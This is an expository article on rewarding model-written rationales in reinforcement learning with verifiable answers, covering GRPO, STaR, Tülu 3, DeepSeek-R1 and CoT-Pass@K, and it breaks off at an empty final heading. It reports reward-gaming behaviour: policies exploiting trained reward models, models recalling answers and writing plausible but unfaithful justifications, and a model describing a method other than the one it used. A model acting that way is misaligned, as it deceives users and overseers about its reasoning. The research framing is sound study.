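# Reward signals from model-generated rationales on tasks with verifiable answers

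## Rationales, verifiable answers and rewards

A language model usually writes out some reasoning, called a chain of thought or rationale, before it answers a problem. Developers now train models heavily on problems whose answers a computer can check, and they reward the answers that pass. The check covers only the answer, so a rationale with a mistake still receives full reward if the answer is correct. Several methods therefore base some or all of the reward on the rationale itself, using the correctness of its steps, how probable it makes the known answer, or a second model's assessment of it.

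Whether a reward covers the rationale or only the answer matters in practice. A method that gets a training question right by luck will probably fail on the next one, and people often read a rationale to decide whether to trust the answer. But rationales are difficult to reward well, because text can look like good reasoning when it isn't.

### How a model produces a rationale and an answer

A language model generates text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every position it assigns a probability to each possible next token, draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it and goes on. Given a question x, the model first draws a rationale z. It then draws an answer a, with z now part of the text it reads. The probability of the whole response is a product:

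π(z, a | x) = π(z | x) × π(a | x, z)

The symbol π stands for the policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here the policy is the model in training. The model samples its output at random, so the same question yields different rationales on different attempts, and sometimes different answers. A program also has to detect where z ends and a begins. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a training prompt with instructions to put the reasoning inside one pair of tags and the answer inside another.

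The formula allows the answer to depend on the rationale but does not guarantee that it depends on the steps written there. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues traced the features active inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, now an old model, as it added 36 and 59. Some features worked like a lookup table ("something near 36 plus something near 60"), while others did addition. When asked how it got the sum, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying. That method is correct, but it is an incomplete account of what happened inside the model. Researchers call a rationale faithful when it reflects the process that produced the answer. Faithfulness is separate from the quality of the written reasoning, so a reward computed from the text may improve one without the other.

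### What makes an answer verifiable

An answer is verifiable when some procedure can decide whether it is correct. The simplest procedure compares it with a reference answer that is stored with the question and assumed to be correct. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of adding up all the primes below 20. The model writes its working and puts 77 in a box. A short program then extracts the number and compares it with the stored 77, in Lambert's words, "regardless of how the model arrived at it".

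For a program, tests can take the place of a reference. In Lambert's example, the task is to write a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, and three tests check that it returns 0, 1 and 55 for the inputs 0, 1 and 10. Many different programs pass, which is why Lambert and his co-workers changed their working name, "RL with Ground Truth rewards", to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

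A formal proof can be verified more strictly, because the model writes it in a language such as Lean, which lets a program check every inference against the rules of logic. Here the answer is itself a piece of reasoning, and the rationale is any informal text the model wrote while working toward it.

An explanation of opportunity cost, another of Lambert's examples, has no such test because its quality depends on clarity and completeness. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), draws the boundary by evaluation procedure rather than by school subject. In mathematics, a short numerical answer can be checked exactly with little computation, while a proof in ordinary English may need a trained model to assess it. Even the simpler checks make errors, such as rejecting a right answer in an unexpected notation.

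### Reinforcement learning in outline

A reward is a number that the training procedure assigns to a response. Reinforcement learning changes the policy, here the language model, to raise the average reward. The procedure samples several responses to each question, scores them, and adjusts the model's weights to make the better responses more likely and the worse ones less likely. It then repeats the process with the updated model. DeepSeek sampled 16 responses to each of 32 questions at every step, or 512 in all. Nobody has to write example solutions, but because the model learns only from its own responses, training can only reinforce what it already produces at least occasionally.

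Raw rewards are a poor guide to how far the weights should move. If all sixteen responses to an easy question are right, a reward of 1 says nothing about which of them to prefer. Training therefore uses the advantage, a measure of how much better a response scored than some baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a widely used version called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, in which the baseline comes from the other responses to the same question. If G responses receive rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, then response i has the advantage

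Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the G rewards) / (standard deviation of the G rewards)

The update moves the weights in proportion to Aᵢ, making response i more probable if Aᵢ is positive and less probable if it is negative. GRPO also caps the size of each change and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model, which keeps training stable.

Another textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026), works through a group of four responses with rewards 1, 0, 0.5 and 1. The mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation about 0.41, so the advantages are roughly 0.9, −1.5, −0.3 and 0.9. The third response earned a positive reward, but the update makes it slightly less likely because its reward is below the group mean. Adding 10 to every reward or doubling them all would leave the advantages unchanged.

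A reward can train a model to prefer one rationale over another only if it gives them different scores. Two responses in the same group with equal rewards get equal advantages, whatever their rationales contain. If every response in the group gets the same reward, the numerator of each advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the preference.

Lambert discusses how dividing by the standard deviation produces large advantages on questions where nearly all responses agree, because the deviation is small. With 0/1 rewards, a single success among sixteen attempts gets an advantage of about 3.9, while each success gets exactly 1 when eight of the sixteen succeed. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, which reduces these advantages to 0.94 and 0.5. Lambert notes that the variant therefore gives less weight to a rare success on a hard question, even though that success may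 be the most useful response in the batch.

In the basic version, every token of a response receives the same advantage. If a rationale has nine good lines and one false one, and its answer is right, the update makes all ten lines more likely. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version with a score at the end of each reasoning step. It normalises these scores and gives each token the sum of the normalised scores for the steps that end at or after it. This version can assign credit more precisely, provided there is a way to score each step.

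### Rewards for answers, rewards for text, and reasons written by judges

Phrases such as "rationale reward" cover at least three arrangements that have little in common.

A rationale can receive an outcome reward, which depends only on its answer. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) uses a typical rule for numerical problems, giving a reward of 1 if the model's number is within 0.00001 of the reference and 0 otherwise. The scoring doesn't use the rationale's text, although the training update changes the probability of every token in it.

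In another, the reward comes from the rationale's own text. The same paper defines a process reward as the number of correct steps divided by the total number of steps, and a mixture of the two:

R = λ × R(process) + (1 − λ) × R(outcome)

with λ set to 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1. Other rewards of this kind count no steps at all. A likelihood reward, for instance, is the probability that a model gives the reference answer after reading the rationale.

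In the remaining arrangement, the rationale is written by a judge rather than the policy. A judge is a language model that scores another model's response, often after writing out its reasons. Those reasons may be poor even when the score is right. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) trains a judge that compares two responses. The judge gets 1 or 0 for agreeing with the human verdict, and a second score for how well its listed reasons match the ones people gave. The method multiplies the two scores, so the reward for a correct verdict with no matching reason is zero. This reward goes only to the judge, and whether the policy then learns to reason better is a separate question.

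The field's terms make these cases harder to distinguish. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, but an "outcome reward model" is a trained model that may take in much more. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), it receives the problem and the whole reasoning trajectory and returns one number, which may stand for correctness, human preference or something else. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes it more narrowly, as a model that assigns a reward at the final answer. Readers therefore have to check what text the model was given.

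### Sound rationales

A rationale is sound when its steps are true and together justify the answer. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (Chu, Damm and colleagues, 2026) assesses these two conditions separately for questions that combine several facts from supplied documents. It checks whether the evidence and earlier steps support each step, and whether the steps address the question and establish the answer the model submitted. In one example, the model had to say which of two films has the director who was born first. It correctly worked out that Norman Jewison, who directed *Moonstruck*, was born before Nicole Holofcener, who directed *Please Give*, but then answered *Please Give*.

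Human annotators labelled 2,598 responses from three fairly small open models. The answer was right in 81.4% of the responses, but the reasoning passed both tests in only 73.7%. At least 200 right answers, more than 9% of the total, therefore had faulty reasoning. Stronger models may well do better. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance, the annotators' agreement was 0.99 on whether an answer was correct and 0.73 on whether a step was sound. They found steps harder to judge than answers even with the documents in front of them, and the same difficulty applies to an automatic reward for reasoning.

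An answer and the reasoning given for it can each be right or wrong, which gives four combinations. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) bases its evaluation on these four combinations. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) calls a right answer with wrong or irrelevant reasoning a lucky guess.

### Four rationales for one fraction

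A very small problem is enough to compare the different rewards. The question is "Simplify 16/64", and the reference answer is 1/4. Suppose that the policy produces these four responses:

| | Rationale | Answer | Answer correct? | Rationale sound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Both numbers divide by 16. 16 ÷ 16 = 1 and 64 ÷ 16 = 4." | 1/4 | yes | yes |
| B | "There is a 6 on the top and a 6 on the bottom. Cancel the sixes, which leaves 1 over 4." | 1/4 | yes | no |
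| C | "Both numbers divide by 16. 16 ÷ 16 = 1 and 64 ÷ 16 = 3." | 1/3 | no | no |
| D | "The answer is 1/4." | 1/4 | yes | no |

Rationale B's cancellation of the sixes in 16/64 is an old curiosity. In his foreword to Ekhad (2017), *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations*, Doron Zeilberger retells Haim Shapira's story of cancelling the sixes in front of a class of engineering students, who raised no objection for more than a minute. The trick works on this fraction because 1 × 64 = 16 × 4. *Characterising Solutions of Anomalous Cancellation* (Saha, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) starts from this identity. The trick works on hardly any other fractions; for example, cancelling the twos in 12/24 gives 1/4 instead of 1/2. A policy that learned B's method would have learned a false rule that happened to score well on this problem.

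A good reward for reasoning should rank A first. B has the right answer but an invalid step, so it tests whether a reward can detect the error. C uses the correct method but makes one arithmetic slip. A reward that depends only on the answer gives C zero, as it would gibberish, while one that counts good steps may score a wrong result too highly. D contains nothing false, and it would count as sound if soundness required only true statements from which the answer follows, since any statement follows from itself. To justify an answer, a rationale must give grounds for it to someone who does not already know it. D may also score highly under any reward based on how probable the reference answer becomes after the rationale, because a model with "the answer is 1/4" in its context is likely to repeat it.

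Cases like B and C occur in practice. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026) sorted model solutions by whether the answer and the process were right. Human raters judged the process with the help of arithmetic checkers. Lucky guesses received rewards close to those of good solutions, and near misses received rewards close to those of bad ones. This is true by definition for a reward that depends only on the answer, but the result is more informative because the comparison also included two reward models trained to score individual steps.

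The ranking of B, C and D is less obvious. Someone who only needs the fraction would choose B or D. A teacher would probably prefer C, because the student who wrote it will get the next fraction right if they divide more carefully.

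## Rewarding a rationale when its final answer is correct

The simplest way to reward a rationale is to give it the same reward as its final answer. This assumes that reasoning that leads to correct answers is better, on average, than reasoning that leads to incorrect ones.

Rewarding a rationale when its final answer is correct is attractive mostly because written-out solutions are expensive, while questions with known answers are plentiful. Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, studied two financial tasks that follow a fixed procedure. For one of them, deciding whether two numbers in company reports refer to the same fact, they needed eight professional annotators and two financial experts to get rationales for 10,000 examples. They collected only the answers for another 100,000 examples.

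### STaR

The best-known early version is *STaR* (2022), short for Self-Taught Reasoner. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues started with GPT-J, a model of 6 billion parameters that is very weak by present standards, and a small set of worked examples (ten, for one of their datasets). Their procedure is a loop:

1. Put the worked examples in front of each training question and let the model write a rationale and an answer.
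2. Keep the response if its answer equals the reference answer.
3. Give the model each failed question again, this time with the correct answer marked as a hint, and let it write a new rationale. Keep this one too if it ends in the right answer.
4. Delete the hint from the retries, so that they look as if the model had found the answer unaided.
5. Fine-tune the original GPT-J on everything kept, which means adjusting its weights to make those texts more probable. Go back to step 1 with the new model, and stop when accuracy no longer rises.

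Zelikman and colleagues call step 3 rationalization. They added it because the model otherwise gets no training signal from questions it cannot solve, and it stops improving once it solves no new ones. Step 5 always restarts from the original model to avoid overfitting, so improvements carry over between rounds through the training set.

The method was tested on CommonsenseQA, which has five-choice questions about everyday life (such as "What could you carry a small dog in?"), and on GSM8K, which has grade-school word problems that take two to eight calculation steps. All figures below are percentages of questions that GPT-J answered correctly.

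| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, answers only | 20.9 | 3.0 |
| Worked examples in the prompt, with rationales | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuned on answers only | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without hints | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with hints | 72.5 | 10.7 |

Training on self-written rationales clearly beat training on answers alone, even though the version without hints used only about 70% of the training questions in CommonsenseQA and a quarter of those in GSM8K. On CommonsenseQA, training on rationales reached 72.5% accuracy, close to the 73.0% of a GPT-3 model thirty times larger that was fine-tuned to answer directly.

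The case for the hint is weaker. On GSM8K it added 0.6 points, or about eight of the 1,319 test questions, and the run with hints also had twelve extra rounds of training. On CommonsenseQA it added 3.7 points when the prompts used during fine-tuning included the worked examples, and 9 points, from 60.9% to 69.9%, when they did not.

Its most visible effect was on a third task, adding two whole numbers. Without hints, the model had to become good at sums of one length before it improved on the next. With hints, it learned several lengths at once, and its accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after one round.

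The loop also needs something to start from. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not get going even on arithmetic.

### Why keeping only successes is a policy gradient

STaR looks like ordinary supervised learning with a filter in front, but the filter does the work of a reward. Let R be 1 if the answer a is correct and 0 otherwise. The average reward on a question x is then the probability p that the model answers it correctly:

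p = Σ π(z, a | x) × R(a)

where the sum runs over all possible rationales z and answers a. A policy gradient method changes the weights in the direction that raises this average fastest. Since the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π,

∇p = Σ π(z, a | x) × R(a) × ∇log π(z, a | x)

This is an average over the model's own responses, so training can estimate it by sampling. A wrong response has R = 0 and contributes nothing, while a correct one contributes the gradient of its log-probability, which is the direction that fine-tuning on that response would follow. Discarding the wrong responses and fine-tuning on the rest is therefore a policy gradient step with a 0/1 reward. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) gives the supervised loss in this equivalence, which is computed from the log-probabilities of the responses that are kept.

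Zelikman and colleagues call STaR an approximation to this gradient because it uses the model's most probable response instead of a random sample and takes many steps on the same batch of data. Using the most probable response reduces noise but explores fewer rationales. They also tried replacing the hint with more random sampling, but this produced more correct answers with wrong reasoning, and the resulting models were worse than those trained with neither the hint nor the added randomness. Later methods, which use much stronger models, routinely sample at random.

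Those methods also subtract a baseline, as GRPO does with the group mean. A fixed baseline b doesn't change the gradient on average, because it adds only b × Σ ∇π, which is 0 since the probabilities always sum to 1. But it does change individual updates. Without a baseline, STaR ignores a wrong response, whereas GRPO makes it less likely.

The way a method scales its updates also affects how much each question counts. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) cites recent findings that, with 0/1 rewards, many RLVR algorithms perform gradient ascent on some function of p instead of p itself. If we ignore GRPO's safeguards on update size and assume a large group, dividing by the standard deviation turns ∇p into ∇p / √(p(1 − p)), the gradient of 2 arcsin √p. A filter that sampled until it had a fixed number of successes for every question would follow ∇p / p, the gradient of log p. All three functions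 increase with p, so raising the success rate on a single question improves each of them, but they give hard questions different weights. At a success rate of 1%, plain policy gradient gives ∇p a weight of 1, GRPO about 10, and the fixed-number filter 100.

### What the hint changes

When the prompt includes the answer, the model samples rationales from a different distribution than the one it will use later without the answer. Zelikman and colleagues suggest treating this as off-policy learning, which means training a policy on responses that another policy produced. The standard correction weights each response by its probability without the answer in the prompt, divided by its probability with it. STaR omits this weight, so a rationale that the model would almost never write unaided counts as much as one it writes all the time. This lets the model learn from hard questions, but it also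 lets poor justifications into the training set.

The filter offers little protection here, because a model that has seen the answer can simply copy it. An appendix to *STaR* gives an example. The model had to say where a man might have been while he waited, coffee in hand, for his wife to come from France. The options include an airport and a train station, and the dataset counts the train station as correct. The model's rationale was that people wait for flights at an airport, and its next sentence was "Therefore, the answer is train station". This came from experiments that included hinted examples in the training data, where the model seemed to have learned that the final answer always matched the hint. (The reference answer is itself debatable, so the hint was pushing the model away from a reasonable conclusion.)

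The same thing could happen with 16/64. Suppose the policy writes C, which contains the error 64 ÷ 16 = 3, and STaR then gives it the answer 1/4. The retry might correct the division and produce A. It might also be "64 ÷ 16 = 3, so the answer is 1/4", which the filter would keep too.

### Tülu 3 and DeepSeek-R1

The work that named RLVR, *Tulu 3* (2024), presents it as a simplified form of this kind of bootstrapping. It has no hints and no separate filtering stage. Lambert, one of its authors, also lists some intermediate steps, among them VinePPO, which gave binary rewards for correct answers to mathematics questions. The Tülu 3 objective for a prompt x and response y is to maximise the average of

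v(x, y) − β × KL

where v is 10 if a program finds the answer correct and 0 otherwise. KL is a measure of how far the policy has drifted from the model it started as, and β sets the price of drifting. The 10 has meaning only relative to β: a reward of 1 with a tenth of the penalty would define the same goal.

The training set had roughly 30,000 prompts from GSM8K, MATH (a harder mathematics set), and instructions with constraints that a program can check. The algorithm was PPO, the predecessor of GRPO. PPO trains a second network to predict the reward and uses its prediction as the baseline. A response that reached the length limit before finishing lost 10 points.

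The gains were modest. For the 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K and from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH. For the 70-billion-parameter model, it stayed at 93.5% on GSM8K and rose from 62.3% to 63.0% on MATH. The answer check alone worked better than the check combined with a trained reward model's score. Lowering β let the policy drift further, which usually reduced its average score across all benchmarks.

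*DeepSeek-R1* had a far more dramatic result. Its first model, R1-Zero, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, with no worked solutions to imitate. Over 10,400 training steps its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The comparison with Tülu 3 says little about the two rewards, since the models, the benchmarks and the amount of prior tuning all differed. The R1-Zero reward was

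R = R(accuracy) + R(format)

with equal weights. The accuracy term was an ordinary answer check or set of tests. The format term rewarded the model for using the designated tags, whatever the reasoning between them contained. DeepSeek left trained reward models out of this stage, chiefly because it had seen policies learn to exploit them.

R1-Zero's rationales were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the full R1 model, DeepSeek therefore added the proportion of words in the intended language to the reward, even though this slightly lowered performance. This term depends on the text of the rationale, but it doesn't measure whether the steps are correct.

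### How current models use it

Reasoning models from 2026 still have the answer check at the centre, with more terms around it. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) gives an unusually full account. Its reward is

R = R(task) + 0.5 × R(language) − 0.25 × R(length)

In mathematics and science, R(task) comes from comparing the extracted final answer with the reference, using either algebra software or an AI judge. In competitive programming, it comes from tests. The language term is 1 minus 0.005 for each non-English word in the rationale. The length term is the question's pass rate multiplied by the fraction of the token limit that the response used, so long reasoning lowers the reward more on easy questions than on hard ones. Microsoft AI removed the length term for the last stage of training, when responses could run to 128,000 tokens.

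The system samples 128 responses per question and trains only on questions with a pass rate between 10% and 80%, which excludes questions whose responses nearly all receive the same reward. It also rewrites most multiple-choice questions as open-ended ones, since a model can often guess the right option. It turns proof problems into questions with a checkable answer and drops those it can't convert.

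This recipe still uses STaR's loop, under the name self-distillation. When a training run collapsed or a better base model became available, Microsoft AI collected about a million rationales from the earlier run, fine-tuned a fresh checkpoint on them and resumed reinforcement learning from there. It kept only rationales with correct answers, mainly because it had more than enough of them. In its tests, including rationales with wrong answers worked about as well.

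Pang and colleagues similarly found that, on their number-matching task, corrupting a quarter of the rationales in the supervised stage did little harm as long as the corrupted rationales still followed the task's usual pattern. Both results suggest that this stage mostly teaches a model how to lay out its reasoning, and that STaR's filter may matter less than it seems. But in both cases reinforcement learning on answers came afterwards and could have repaired the damage.

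Other developers combine the same components differently. For its V4 series, DeepSeek trained separate experts for different domains, each with supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO, and then merged them into one model. Kimi applied the approach to K2.5, in which one model assigns parts of a task to several copies that work in parallel. Its reward adds two terms to the task score, one for starting parallel copies and one for the share of those copies that finish. The emphasis shifts from parallel work to task success during training.

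Extra terms in a reward can make its curve misleading. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes agents that lose points for faults such as calling a tool that doesn't exist. For the agent trained on office knowledge work, the reward after penalties rose from 58.9% to 80.2%, while the task score without penalties rose from 69.3% to 80.3%. About half of the apparent gain came from the agent learning to avoid penalties.

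The same agent's success rate on a single attempt rose from 73.3% to 89.3%, while the share of tasks it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 90.7% to 98.1%. Most of the improvement thus came from solving more reliably the tasks it could already solve sometimes, as expected from a method that reinforces successes. However, the share of tasks it never solved in 32 attempts also fell, from 9.3% to 1.9%.

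### The four rationales and the credit-assignment problem

An outcome reward gives the four responses to "Simplify 16/64" the scores 1, 1, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.433, which produces these advantages under GRPO:

| | Rationale | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Divides both numbers by 16 | 1 | +0.58 |
| B | Cancels the sixes | 1 | +0.58 |
| C | Divides by 16, but gets 64 ÷ 16 = 3 | 0 | −1.73 |
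| D | States the answer | 1 | +0.58 |

Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so the update reinforces "Cancel the sixes" as strongly as A's correct division. It also penalizes every token in C, including its true first sentence, "Both numbers divide by 16".

A also opens with that sentence, and is identical to C until one has 4 where the other has 3. The shared text receives +0.58 from A and −1.73 from C, a total of −1.15, so this update discourages the only valid method in the group while encouraging the openings of B and D. The credit-assignment problem is the problem of working out which parts of a long sequence deserve credit or blame for its result.

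The additional terms in real recipes don't help with this problem. Suppose that the DeepSeek-R1 reward gives one point for accuracy and one for format, and that only A omits the tags. The scores become 1, 2, 1 and 2, and the advantages −1, +1, −1 and +1. A, the only sound rationale, now gets the same advantage as C, which has the wrong answer. Microsoft AI's length term would score D above A because D is shorter, although the difference is negligible for texts this brief.

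Some of this unfairness disappears with more samples. Averaged over many responses, the change in a token's probability is proportional to how much that token changes the chance of a right answer, given the text before it. After "64 ÷ 16 =", a 4 leads to the right answer and a 3 to a wrong one, so training gradually makes 4 more likely and 3 less likely. Once the model reliably writes 4, the opening shared with C always leads to the right answer and is no longer at a disadvantage.

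The averaging takes a lot of data, though. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the binary reward as simple but high in variance because the feedback is sparse. The reward provides at most one bit of information per response, and a current model's response may be tens of thousands of tokens long.

Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 is invalid, but it gives the correct answer, 1/4, every time. No matter how many responses the procedure samples for this question, that step will never score lower than a valid one, and it will score higher as long as the model sometimes makes division errors. Evidence against the step has to come from other questions, such as 12/24, where cancelling the twos gives the wrong answer.

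## Whether rewarding correct answers favours sound reasoning

The example of cancelling the sixes shows that an answer check can keep rewarding bad reasoning on a single question. But bad reasoning leads to wrong answers on most questions, so rewarding right answers might still favour good reasoning on average, even though nobody checks the steps. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) states this idea as a theorem about GRPO.

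### The theorem

Wen and colleagues call a rationale correct if it is logically accurate and complete, which is close to what "sound" means here. Let s be the share of the policy's rationales that are sound. A sound rationale ends in the right answer with probability α, and an unsound one with probability β. The theorem assumes that:

1. the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one;
2. α is greater than β;
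3. the group of responses is large enough for its mean and standard deviation to be close to their expected values, and it contains both right and wrong answers.

The mean reward is then

μ = sα + (1 − s)β

and, because every reward is 0 or 1, the standard deviation is σ = √(μ(1 − μ)). A sound rationale earns α on average, so its expected advantage is (α − μ)/σ. For an unsound one it is (β − μ)/σ. Substituting the formula for μ gives

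sound: (1 − s)(α − β)/σ

unsound: −s(α − β)/σ

If α exceeds β, the first expression is positive and the second negative. Wen and colleagues conclude that each update makes sound rationales more likely, so that s keeps rising.

Suppose only a fifth of the rationales are sound, with α = 0.9 and β = 0.3. Out of 100 responses, 18 of the 20 sound ones and 24 of the 80 unsound ones have the right answer. The mean reward is 0.42 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so the expected advantage is +0.97 for a sound rationale and −0.24 for an unsound one.

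Yet 24 of the 42 rewarded rationales (57%) are unsound, and each gets the same advantage, +1.18, as a sound rationale with a right answer. Unsound rationales have a negative average advantage only because the other 56 have wrong answers and get −0.85 each. If α and β stay the same, the unsound share of rewarded rationales falls to 25% at s = 0.5 and to under 4% at s = 0.9.

Wen and colleagues expect the gap between α and β to widen during training, which would speed this up. In the ideal case, where α is 1 and β is 0, the two advantages at s = 0.2 would be +2 and −0.5.

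### Where the premises can fail

For finished rationales, α > β is close to true by definition, since an accurate and complete derivation nearly always ends in the right answer. But the first few lines of a response usually set its method, before any slips occur. Training therefore reinforces the method, and the relevant success rate includes attempts that use the method but go wrong.

Suppose a model can either work through a long, honest derivation, which succeeds 60% of the time, or recall the answer from its pretraining data and surround it with text that looks like reasoning, which succeeds 80% of the time. If a fifth of the responses attempt the derivation, the mean reward is 0.76. The derivation then has an expected advantage of −0.37 and recall has one of +0.09, so training makes derivations rarer. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes this outcome as a low-effort strategy, in which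 the model retrieves or guesses an answer and then writes a plausible justification for it.

Wen and colleagues accept that their assumption can fail and that training may then reinforce a model's biases. In the conference version, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) suspect that this caused R1-Zero's poor readability and mixing of languages. They don't test this, and an argument that is hard to read can still be valid.

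Another difficulty is that β averages over very different kinds of unsound rationale. In the example with 80 unsound responses, suppose that 10 are recalled answers, all of them right, and that 14 of the other 70 are right by luck. β is still 24/80, or 0.3. But the expected advantage is +1.18 for the recalled answers, +0.97 for the sound rationales and −0.45 for the other unsound ones. Training reinforces any kind of rationale whose success rate is above the mean reward. The theorem still holds, but training reinforces the recalled answers more strongly than the sound rationales.

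This selection also changes β. As the careless attempts disappear, recalled answers make up a growing share of the remaining unsound rationales, and β rises toward 1. It eventually passes α, and training then works against sound reasoning. Wen and colleagues expect β to fall instead. The outcome depends largely on whether a shortcut works across questions, because all questions train the same weights. Training on other fractions, where cancelling digits fails, can teach the policy to stop doing it. Recall works on every question whose answer the model has memorised, and a training set of well-known competition problems may contain many of those.

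The assumption of a large group matters most when sound rationales are rare. If 1% of rationales are sound, 85% of groups of sixteen contain none, and the update can only favour some unsound rationales over others. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) shows, in an idealised model with one correct and one incorrect mode of response, that training can settle on the incorrect mode before a rare correct response is sampled. A lucky guess also does more harm in a small group. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that a guessed answer gets the same large advantage as a reasoned one. This is a particular problem when there are few possible answers, as in multiple-choice questions.

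Finally, a negative average advantage does not guarantee that a behaviour becomes less common. The same weights produce every response, so an update that makes one response more likely also affects similar ones. *Gradient Coupling* (2025) examined agents trained with GRPO that kept repeating actions pointlessly. Such flawed actions often appear more frequently in failed attempts than in successful ones, so their average advantage should be negative. Yet the repetition did not decrease, and the agents repeated some actions more consistently.

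### CoT-Pass@K

The theorem predicts a direction only under certain assumptions, so experiments have to show whether real training follows it. Wen and colleagues approached this question through a dispute over Pass@K, the probability that at least one of K sampled responses has the right answer. In 2025, Yue and colleagues had found that models trained with RLVR beat their base models when K is 1, but the base models catch up and often overtake them when K is large. This suggested that RLVR only makes a model quicker to find solutions it could already produce.

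Wen and colleagues replied that many of the base model's late successes are right answers with bad reasoning. They proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts a response only if its answer is right and a judge also accepts its rationale. If C of G sampled responses have the right answer, and D of those also have an accepted rationale, then

Pass@K = 1 − (ways to choose K from the G − C others) / (ways to choose K from all G)

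and CoT-Pass@K is the same with D in place of C. Among the four responses to "Simplify 16/64", three have the right answer and only A is sound. Any two of them include at least one right answer, so Pass@2 is 1. Three of the six possible pairs leave out A, so CoT-Pass@2 is 0.5 with a perfect judge.

The main experiment compared Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which was trained with RLVR on about 17,000 mathematics problems. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, the base model caught up on Pass@K as expected, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K at every K up to 1,024. The difference was smaller on two easier benchmarks, and the trained model did not improve on the base model on a third, which had many physics problems.

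One of the base model's lucky answers came from a problem about rhombi whose corners lie on a hyperbola. The model got the right answer, 480, by assuming that the rhombus was a square, which isn't given in the problem.

Wen and colleagues also repeated the DAPO training to see when the change happened. The share of right answers with an accepted rationale rose from the earliest steps. After 400 steps, nearly all responses to most training questions were right, but for the median question the judge accepted only about 70% of the rationales behind the right answers. Once every answer in a group is right, training cannot improve this share any further, even though s is still well below 1.

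Wen and colleagues also ran a test that did not depend on the judge's verdicts. They fine-tuned copies of the same base model on rationales from different stages of training and measured their accuracy on AIME. Later rationales produced more accurate models, and fine-tuning on rationales from the finished model almost reproduced that model's single-attempt accuracy. The trend also held for rationales in which the judge had found errors. Part of the benefit could come from the layout of the later rationales, since results from Microsoft AI and from Pang and colleagues suggest that this kind of fine-tuning mostly teaches layout.

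The gain in CoT-Pass@K may also depend on the starting model. For a model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's rationales, RLVR in mathematics improved single attempts but made no clear difference at large K. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) concludes more generally that RLVR raises accuracy without reliably improving the quality of the reasoning.

### How much the judge notices

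Checking thousands of long rationales by hand was impractical, so Wen and colleagues used a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters as the judge. The model assessed each rationale three times, and the researchers checked some of the hardest cases themselves. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested this judge and two larger ones on solutions with deliberate errors. They took 720 correct solutions by two small Qwen3.5 models and made four altered copies of each. The table gives the percentage that each judge accepted by majority vote.

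| Version of the solution | Wen and colleagues' judge | Qwen3.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 90 | 98 | 93 |
| One wrong number in the middle | 92 | 98 | 93 |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted | 87 | 92 | 85 |
| Wrong final answer only | 71 | 34 | 18 |
| Same wrong answer throughout the reasoning | 62 | 54 | 25 |

A wrong number in the middle of a solution didn't affect any judge's verdict. The two larger judges mostly checked whether the final answer was right, and they accepted wrong answers more often when the reasoning agreed with them. The original judge also accepted most wrong answers. These acceptances don't distort CoT-Pass@K directly, because it never counts a wrong answer, but they show that the judge checked little.

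The altered solutions are imperfect substitutes for real mistakes. Taşaltı and colleagues did not check whether each altered number affected later steps, and a human marker might also forgive an isolated slip. The judges do reject some rationales. Qwen3.6 accepted the rationales for 61.6% of the right answers from the older Qwen2.5 models and for 94.8% of those from newer small models. The average difference between Pass@64 and CoT-Pass@64 was therefore 19.7 points for the older models and only 4.1 for the newer ones. All four judges that assessed the older models, including the original one, found a difference of about 20 points.

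Wen and colleagues never trained their policy to satisfy this judge, so training did not directly reward it for fooling the judge. Their comparison is therefore still some evidence that RLVR removed obvious errors, such as treating a rhombus as a square. But a rationale the judge accepts may still be unsound, and the 70% acceptance rate at the end of training probably overstates the share of sound rationales.

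### Miracle steps and other lucky answers

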